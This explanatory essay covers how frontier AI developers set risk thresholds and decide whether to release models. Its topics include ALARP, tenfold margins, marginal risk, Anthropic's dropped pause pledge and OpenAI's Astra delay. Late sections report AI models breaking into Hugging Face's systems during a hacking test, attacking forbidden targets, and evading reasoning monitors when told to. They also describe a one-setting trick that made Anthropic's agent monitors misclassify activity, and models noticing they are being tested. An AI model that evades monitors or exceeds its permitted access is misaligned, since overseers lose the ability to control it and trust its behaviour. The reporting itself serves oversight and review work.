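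Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to convert the companies' cyberattack thresholds to a common unit, expected harm per year. A model can currently reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI considers what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm it would add. Anterola and colleagues produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but when they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

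Like a capability threshold, a strict risk threshold gives a company an incentive to conclude that it is below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies choose their capability thresholds. This seems right for the pandemic risk, because a company that refused to release a model at 1 in 9,999 but released it at 1 in 10,001 would be relying far too heavily on its own guess.

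A safety margin is one partial remedy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to account for tests that fail to draw out a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and people who get round the safeguards. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a tenfold safety margin, the developer could go ahead only if its estimate of the risk were below 1 in 100,000.

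### As low as reasonably practicable

Since 1974, British safety law has required organisations to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Engineers call a risk that meets this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Suppose the developer could raise the share of added ransom attacks that its safeguards stop from 70% to 90%. That would save $60 million a year, but slower checks and wrongly blocked customers would cost $150 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company would not make the change. Under ALARP it would have to, unless a cost of 2.5 times the saving counts as grossly disproportionate. This example may help explain why critics complain that the phrase is vague and that the principle can hold back innovation.

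Fraser and Bello y Villarino defend the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023). The European Commission had proposed that companies should reduce the risks of high-risk AI "as far as possible". Taken literally, that would mean spending without limit, so in practice how much was enough would depend on a vaguely defined "state of the art". They prefer ALARP because judges have long experience of deciding what is reasonable, and it makes companies weigh costs and benefits openly in each case.

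*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests handling existential risk with ALARP, the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Even a negligible chance of killing everyone seems to make the expected harm infinite, which would rule out releasing anything. ALARP helps only if somebody first gives the catastrophe a finite value, because no safeguard would be disproportionately expensive compared with an infinite harm.

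Developers also can't use the principle to decide whether to release a model at all. A developer that had paid for every reasonable safeguard might still have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a pandemic. Many industries therefore apply ALARP only to risks below an upper threshold and reject any risk above it, however much it would cost to reduce.

### Saunders's tenfold margin

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits of 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because a small mistake in the estimate could mean the harms are greater. He suggests that benefits of ten times the harms might be enough for someone confident that their estimate isn't wrong by a factor of ten.

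The hypothetical release has a benefit-to-harm ratio of 4.6 to 1, well short of ten to one. To reach ten to one, the developer would have to reduce total expected harm to $500 million a year, which means a pandemic risk below about 1 in 24,000.

Saunders also requires the company to count harm to outsiders, examine benefits as rigorously as harms, and have independent people review the case. He ranks kinds of evidence from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Near the middle is evidence that developers have patched a model to stop a particular dangerous behaviour they saw in testing. He considers relying on this unacceptably dangerous where the risk is catastrophic, since developers who don't understand a fault can't know how many similar ones remain.

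A commenter on the essay objected that a tenfold margin would be "crippling" for many organisations. For example, AI companies probably can't stop determined thieves from stealing their research secrets, so even a fairly responsible company might fail the test by continuing its work. The commenter also imagined an American government project with an 8% chance of letting AI take over, competing with a Chinese project whose chance was 50%. Even if the American project completely replaced the Chinese one, the risk it removed would be only about six times the risk it created, so the Americans would have to stand aside. The commenter acknowledged that a crippling rule could still be a good one.

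Saunders has partly retreated from the tenfold margin. He no longer endorses it when people are comparing percentage points of existential risk, and he called it "sort of a crutch". He wants something closer to a 95% chance that the action is net-positive, after allowing for one's own bias. He is still suspicious of anyone who finds that benefits and harms almost exactly balance and decides to ship.

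Assuming the other estimates are right, the developer would pass this new test only if it were 95% sure that the yearly chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 2,000. It would fail if it gave equal weight to ten experts and just one of them put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

The 95% test addresses Saunders's worry that a company might be wrong, but it doesn't account for how badly wrong the company might be. For example, a developer passes if it is 96% sure that the chance of a pandemic is negligible and thinks there is a 4% probability that it is 1 in 50 a year, even though the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.02 × $10 trillion, or $8 billion a year. The test therefore makes more sense alongside the expected-value calculation than in place of it.

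### Limits that no benefit can justify

Saunders was disturbed that the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", the most dangerous level. He recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine ever wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such models until it had reduced the risk, and he credits the company with making that commitment.

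The executive's question was reasonable, because any absolute rule will occasionally forbid something worthwhile. But a company that thinks it has found an exception may have talked itself into it by overestimating the benefits. If most apparent exceptions are mistakes, the company does better to follow the rule every time.

Some limits concern rights more than numbers. Wrongly imprisoning one person is not acceptable just because a million others save a minute each. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes large-scale discrimination among its intolerable risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites a G7 statement that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "undermine democratic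 values". The profile also suggests that a company could rule out agents capable enough at manipulation or deception to cause physical or psychological harm.

Nobody can apply a limit of zero to the risk of accidents or misuse, because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. The company therefore has to choose a number above zero, and benefits can reasonably affect that choice. Koessler and colleagues explain that when regulators refuse to consider benefits above an "unacceptable" line, they mean that nobody may weigh benefits when applying the line. Regulators should still consider benefits when deciding where to draw it.

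Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations convinced them that it would not. Saunders isn't sure what probability of doom would have been too high for the test to go ahead, but thinks 1 in 1,000 probably would have been.

If the developer adopted 1 in 1,000 as its limit for the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, the release would pass with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, but over ten years of use the total chance would be about 1 in 1,000. The limit therefore means little unless the developer states what period it covers and whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them combined. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with a single limit for all three, they set it at 100 in a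 million, close to the sum of the old limits.

### Absolute and marginal risk

All the figures so far are absolute. Marginal risk is only what the model adds beyond the risk that rival systems already create.

The developer found earlier that rivals would supply 60% of the benefits. If they would also supply 60% of the harms, the release adds $2 billion of benefits and $436 million of harms.

| Comparison | Benefits | Harms | Ratio |
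|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute benefits, absolute harms | $5bn | $1.09bn | 4.6 to 1 |
| Marginal benefits, marginal harms | $2bn | $0.436bn | 4.6 to 1 |
| Absolute benefits, marginal harms | $5bn | $0.436bn | 11.5 to 1 |

The ratio is the same in the first two rows because benefits and harms shrink in proportion, although the net gain falls from $3.91 billion to $1.56 billion. The last row mistakenly credits the release with benefits customers would have had anyway, while attributing most of the harm to rivals. With this mistake, the release would exceed Saunders's original margin. A company could easily make it if its sales team reported everything customers save, while its safety team reported only the small amount the model adds to what criminals already have.

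The assumption of equal shares also needs evidence. If rivals have weak safeguards and would supply 90% of the harm, the marginal ratio rises to 18 to 1. If the new model is the first that could really help someone start a pandemic, rivals might supply only 10% of the harm, and the ratio falls to 2 to 1.

Marginal risk matters because a company controls only its own model. If gangs would switch to an equally good rival model, withholding the company's own does not protect anyone. European transport regulators have set a precedent by requiring new systems to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal figures for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for those it creates, such as a model escaping control.

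Marginal risk can be measured against several baselines. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists unaided humans, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

The comparison with existing models is the most worrying. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, 20 releases could multiply the total risk by nearly seven, even if no single release looks dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

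Companies can also use each other's models to excuse their own. Suppose two developers sell equally dangerous models and a gang needs only one for its attacks. If either withdrew its model, the gang would use the other's, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the attacks continue. GovAI found this reasoning in some companies' safety frameworks, which let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

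The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one company's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the industry had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, one of ten equal developers would still account for 1 in 1,000, the level Saunders thought was probably too high.

It makes sense to calculate both the marginal and the absolute figures. The marginal figure shows what a company's own decision changes, and the absolute figure shows whether the whole industry is doing something it should not. Anthropic's policy already requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution to the total is fairly small.

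### What three months of delay would buy

Suppose three more months of safety work would halve the chance of a pandemic, to 1 in 20,000 a year. The delay would cost the world a quarter of a year's net value, which is $3.91 billion ÷ 4, or about $980 million. After the release, the lower risk would save $500 million a year in expected harm, so the delay would pay for itself in about two years. Marginal figures give the same payback period, because the cost falls to $391 million and the saving to $200 million a year.

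This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The yearly benefits and harms stay constant, and customers use the model for at least two years.
- Customers never recover the three months of lost benefits.
- The work really does halve the risk, the reduction lasts, and the work itself costs very little.
- No rival catches up in the meantime.
- The original chance was 1 in 10,000.

If a rival will match the model six months from now, the delay would lose $500 million of benefits and avoid only about $160 million of harm, so it would not be worthwhile.

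The starting probability matters even more. At 1 in 1,000,000, it would take about 245 years for the delay's benefits to equal its harms. At 1 in 1,000, an immediate release would do more harm than good, and halving the risk would make the harm and good almost equal.

### Who gains and who is at risk

The $5 billion goes to companies that employ 500,000 programmers, which is $10,000 per programmer. The expected loss from a pandemic is spread over eight billion people, at about 12 cents each. Most of these people will never use the model, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk.

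Defenders of cost-benefit analysis sometimes reply that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. The companies could send everyone on Earth 12 cents a year and keep almost $4 billion. But they will not send the money, and someone who dies in a pandemic could not be compensated.

A better reply is that every useful technology puts some bystanders at risk. Aeroplanes occasionally crash onto people who have never flown. If imposing even a tiny risk required consent, nobody could drive a car. The people at risk from one technology also usually benefit from many others. This argument is persuasive when the risks are small and fall on different people each time, but much less so if the same people keep losing out, such as patients in poor countries whose hospitals would cope worst with a pandemic.

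Organisations can take fairness into account while still weighing benefits against harms. They can publish the gains and losses for each group, and set a stricter threshold for harm to especially vulnerable people. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could similarly set a stricter threshold for ransom attacks on hospitals than for attacks on banks.

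Fairness also affects who should set the threshold. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies then have to show that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set them than companies do, because the public bears much of the risk. They say companies should at least define thresholds themselves until regulators act.

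### Probabilities that nobody can estimate well

Most of these rules require a probability, and nobody has a good estimate for the worst harms. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about both how a disaster would unfold and how likely each step is.

The way a developer combines conflicting estimates can decide the result. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, and the developer trusts them equally. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, just above the break-even point, so the release narrowly fails. If the developer takes the midpoint in powers of ten, as forecasters sometimes do, the chance is about 1 in 32,000. Benefits then outweigh harms by 12 to 1, and the release passes even if benefits must be ten times the harms. If each expert is equally likely to be correct, the ordinary average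 is the right one for calculating expected loss.

Working backwards from the break-even point often helps. The developer may not know whether the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, but it doesn't need to, since the expected value is positive in both cases. It only has to ask whether the chance could plausibly be above the break-even point of 1 in 2,000. That question is still hard to answer, but it shows the developer which evidence to look for.

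Planners who work on climate change and natural disasters use a related method called robust decision making. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues mention the method as a possibility for AI, where it is largely untested. The table applies a simple version to the invented release and shows the total net value over three years, with the same assumptions as before.

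| Option | Chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$14.7bn | +$11.7bn | −$15.3bn |
| Release after three months, with half the risk | +$13.5bn | +$12.1bn | −$0.2bn |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay looks good here because it is at most $1.2 billion worse than the best option, whereas releasing now could be $15.3 billion worse and never releasing could be $14.7 billion worse. The developer can make this comparison without knowing which column is correct.

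The organisation still has to decide which probabilities to include as columns. If 1 in 100 is a serious possibility, even the delayed release could have an expected loss of $124 billion over the three years, and refusing to release the model becomes the cautious choice. Someone who thinks 1 in 100 is absurd will leave that column out. The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is then about whether 1 in 100 is believable.

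## Deciding whether to proceed, limit, delay or stop

Some rules support a release given the hypothetical developer's estimates, and others forbid it. Someone must now decide whether the developer should proceed as planned, limit the release, delay it or stop the project.

### Conditions for each choice

A decision to proceed should cover one version of the model, with the safeguards that testers examined. If engineers later loosen a filter, the estimate that safeguards stop 70% of the added ransom attacks no longer applies. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its risk reports describe them, or to track and report the changes. An approval can also have an expiry date, so that somebody has to review the evidence again.

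A limit can apply to customers, tasks or the amount of use. The invented model's customers are programmers, who rarely need help with virology. Suppose the developer blocks advanced biology for everyone except laboratories it has checked. The block removes $100 million of the $5 billion annual benefit, and the developer's experts think it cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic by 60%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Expected harm falls from $1.09 billion to $490 million.

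The limit costs $100 million a year and saves $600 million. The three-month delay considered earlier would cost about $980 million and save $500 million a year. Once the limit is in place, the same delay would save only $200 million a year and take more than five years to pay for itself. A company that compares only "release" with "wait" can miss the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

A developer that delays should set a deadline and write down what work it will do in the meantime, what result would end the delay, and what happens if the deadline arrives without that result. Otherwise the delay can drag on for no reason, or end as soon as a competitor announces something.

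Stopping a release doesn't remove the risk if staff keep using the model. The company should state whether staff may still use the model, who can still access its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run a copy), and whether staff may train a successor. It should also state what evidence would lead it to reconsider the decision.

### What to write down

Someone who was not in the room should be able to see why the decision went the way it did and whether it still holds. For the limited release, a short record might look like this:

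| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release, with advanced biology only for checked laboratories. Approval lapses after six months. |
| Estimates | Benefits of $4.9bn a year. Ransom attacks cost $90m (range: $7m to almost $800m). Pandemic: 1 in 25,000 a year, mostly judgement. |
| Rule | Benefits must exceed harms even at the highest chance of a pandemic that any adviser supports with reasons. |
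| Dissent | The head of biosecurity puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 without the block and 1 in 2,500 with it. |
| Facts that would reverse it | Outside testers get past the block within a week, or new evidence puts the chance above 1 in 2,100. |

If the head of biosecurity's dissenting estimate is right, an unrestricted release would do about twice as much harm as good. The block reduces expected harm to $4.09 billion, against benefits of $4.9 billion, so the release narrowly passes. If the record held only the central estimate, a manager might not see how much the decision depends on the block, and might later remove the block to win a customer.

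Under this rule, one adviser could veto anything by naming a large enough probability, so the developer asks for reasons. The developer should also decide before the release which facts would make it reverse its decision, because afterwards the fear of losing customers could bias its judgement.

Frontier developers already keep parts of such a record. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company documents its safety advisers' decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports whether its past decisions to use certain models internally still seem reasonable. Neither company's policy requires a list of facts that would reverse a decision.

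### Who decides and who can object

At both companies the chief executive has most of the power over a release.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Internal specialists draft the risk report and collect criticism of it | A Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and its safeguards |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses |
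| Board | Usually hears afterwards, but must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Can reverse the decision |

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". This is defensible, because a committee that could stall any decision could also delay an urgent repair. But advisers whom the chief executive appoints and may ignore have little power, so effective oversight depends heavily on whether the board reads their advice and is willing to use its right to reverse decisions.

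Outsiders can find it hard to tell how strong a company's safety staff are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it did so in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. One person doing all three will know the policy well, but is badly placed to notice when their own interpretation is a convenient one. Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting employees report a suspected breach anonymously and choose a recipient who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement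 agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Staff can only object to what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the evidence is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but fewer people can now spot mistakes in the most sensitive parts.

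A channel for reporting breaches doesn't help much when a decision is unwise but breaks no rule. In a 2025 article, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that frontier developers set up an internal audit function, as many large companies do. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board instead of the executives whose work they check. They would look for risk management that isn't working, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that auditors add friction, that they can lose their independence to senior managers, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice.

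In the invented case, an auditor would check whether the board received the head of biosecurity's dissent in its original words, and whether anyone had tested the biology block on the version that customers will use. The auditor would not recalculate the chance of a pandemic.

The people who would bear the harm have the weakest position in these decisions. Under UN and OECD guidance, companies should consult people whom their activities may affect. Anthropic usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders "with relevant expertise", and OpenAI's advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions. Neither company's policy requires it to consult people on the basis that they are at risk.

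Affected people often know things that experts don't. A hospital manager can say how long an emergency department could work from paper records during a ransomware attack, which could change the estimate of the attack's severity. The developer can't consult all eight billion people at risk from a pandemic, but it could ask public health officials and a randomly chosen panel of citizens whether the trade-off between benefits and risks seems fair.

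A developer worried about leaks can describe a risk to a citizens' panel without revealing how the model works. The panel's members don't need to understand the model to judge what they would accept in return for cheaper software, and they don't need a veto. The developer should record their objections alongside those of its staff and publish what it changed as a result, because otherwise the consultation may be only for show.

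### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

The promise had an exception. GovAI explains that the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

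On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
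- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that models crossing its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

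Anthropic decided against defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

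The argument assumes that rivals would carry on regardless, that Anthropic's presence among the leaders makes the world safer, and that a pause would not change anyone else's mind. GovAI accepts that the competition problem is real but questions the last assumption, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have pushed others to act. Defenders of the change reply that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity.

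Events in August 2026 tested the argument a little. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, although Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Anthropic responded that its commitment to safety had not changed. OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks. It is weak evidence about the case that worried Anthropic, a pause long enough to build safeguards that one company may be unable to build alone.

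In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months with an overall assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It lists the safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but does not commit to adopting all of them on its own. Anthropic also added the extra approval for decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk in this rewrite.

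Anthropic still has some conditional duties to delay. One applies when it has a clear lead. Another applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can. A revision in April added that the company may also consider pausing in other cases.

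GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy defaulted to strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if others did not match them. The new policy defaults to weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company did not lower any protection it already had.

GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind, though GovAI had never thought a pause likely. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly.

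It still identifies large gaps. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. If only regulation can solve the competition problem, the company should campaign harder for it. Because outside review is needed only in narrow circumstances, Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework".

Other critics called the change a broken promise. They reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and argued that people had made career decisions because of it. They said a company is not really committed to something if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it becomes hard to keep. Defenders answered that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that leaving in place a promise nobody intended to honour would have misled people more.

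Anthropic's defenders read the text correctly, but the critics seem right about the impression Anthropic gave. An organisation can avoid this problem by putting the exceptions to a promise in the same paragraph as the promise. It also helps to change a rule before a decision depends on it, as Anthropic did with its highest safeguards, because a change in the week of a launch would be much harder to defend.

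### What the policy requires on benefits

Every Anthropic risk report includes a risk-benefit determination. Anthropic must add a separate analysis of benefits only if it finds that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding. In that case, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

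The analysis covers "the benefits, if any" of keeping the existing models or advancing the frontier. The words "if any" are welcome because they allow for there being no benefits. But the policy sets no standard for measuring benefits, so a few general paragraphs could satisfy it.

Anthropic may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. This is a form of the competition argument, and the company could use it to support almost any release. For it to count as evidence, Anthropic would have to name research that only the new model made possible and estimate what would have been lost by waiting a few months.

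### OpenAI's delay of a "Critical" model

Saunders and his colleagues won a commitment from OpenAI not to release a model rated "Critical" until it had reduced the risk. The commitment went untested for years, until OpenAI first released a model with that rating in September 2026.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" to describe what a model can do, and may release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

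OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

The delay began after OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after separate tests suggested that the unreleased Astra was unusually good at cyberattacks.

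- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The largest planned training run was still on hold.
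- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted that run under new security requirements.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the "Critical" rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The delay was expensive for OpenAI, which wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The extra checks could also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities, which kept them from most defenders as well as from criminals.

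OpenAI could cite a simulated test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that one of its protections had weakened. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

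OpenAI had a clear reason for this delay and specific work to do during it, and it combined the pause with a limited release. But it did not announce in advance which test results would end the pause, and its posts contain no estimate of the harm avoided or the benefits lost. Readers can see that the company took precautions, but they cannot judge whether four weeks was too long or too short.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. Some training of Astra continued in August, under stricter controls. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that the new controls were the safeguards its framework called for. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", but it was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

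### Signs that the decision came first

An assessment that arrives late may have had no influence on the decision. The easiest way to check is to compare its date with the dates when the company signed contracts, briefed journalists or booked the launch. Suppose a developer's sales team has promised clients the model by 1 March, and the biosecurity panel first meets on 25 February. The panel members will all know that a request for three more months would be very unwelcome.

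Some overlap between testing and the decision to release is normal, because testing never really ends. When OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, it was still running a new round of attempts to break them, and it released the model two days later. That round may well have found nothing serious, but a company should be able to show that a bad result at that stage would still have stopped the launch.

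Changing a threshold just as a model approaches it is another warning sign. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards for the first time and, in the same month, narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the model's protections, not from theft by employees. It published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, three of which changed the threshold for automated research.

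Frequent changes do not prove bad faith. GovAI approves of them in principle because early thresholds are bound to be flawed. One of the 2026 revisions also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. A company can make its motives easier to judge by applying both the old and new thresholds to its current model and publishing both results. If the model passes only under the new threshold, readers will know to look closely at the reasons for the change.

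A company's past decisions are also evidence of whether it is willing to refuse proposals. If one proposal in ten deserves refusal, a company that decides honestly has about a 59% chance of refusing none of its first five, but only a 4% chance of refusing none of its first 30. A lack of refusals is therefore weak evidence of a problem at a company with a handful of big releases, and much stronger evidence at one that has approved dozens of projects. Some companies drop dangerous ideas before they become formal proposals, so an investigator should ask about those too.

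Outsiders can't easily find out when a company has refused a proposal. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover models it deploys, so a model it decided not to use might never appear in one. Companies could fix this with little effort by publishing a yearly count of the proposals they approved, limited, delayed and stopped, with a one-sentence reason for each refusal.

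## Getting the assessment checked by outsiders

The hypothetical developer's estimates all come from people whose employer wants to sell the model, which can bias the estimates even if those people are honest. The same team chose which paths to harm the assessment would cover, wrote the tests and built the safeguards, so it may have overlooked the same thing at each step. Its managers are also more likely to question a result that delays the launch than one that allows it.

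In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to review it. Anthropic's engineers had missed the flaw even though they had specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without that knowledge (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

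Outsiders make mistakes too, and they usually know less about the system than its builders. How much they can add depends mainly on what the company lets them see.

### Four forms of outside review

| Form | What the outsider sees | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a written report | The company's argument, often with passages the public can't read | Evidence that the company left out |
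| Testing from outside | How the model responds to the outsider's own tests | What happened in training and how staff use the model |
| Assessors inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff | Anything the agreement excludes |
| Government testing | The model, which officials can compare with secret information about threats | Often the same as for other outside testers |

Reviewing a report takes the fewest resources of any outside check. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR read five passages left out of the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. The revisions probably improved the report, but a reviewer who helps improve an argument is no longer judging it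 entirely from outside.

Outside testers can run their own experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some of them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's written reasoning. Where an experiment was too expensive for outsiders to repeat, OpenAI asked them to criticise its method. It changed the experiment in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected.

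Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to humans and giving independent evaluators meaningful access, so that they can examine more than the model's answers.

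The US and UK governments test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Government staff may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no company is allowed to know. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, this work has led to concrete improvements in its systems. The same post lists what a test report should disclose, including the tools the model had, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, and the resources they had. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model failed at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers stopped too soon.

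### What companies did about 179 findings

An outside check is of little use if the company ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then searched for public evidence that anyone had responded to these.

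Companies had no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

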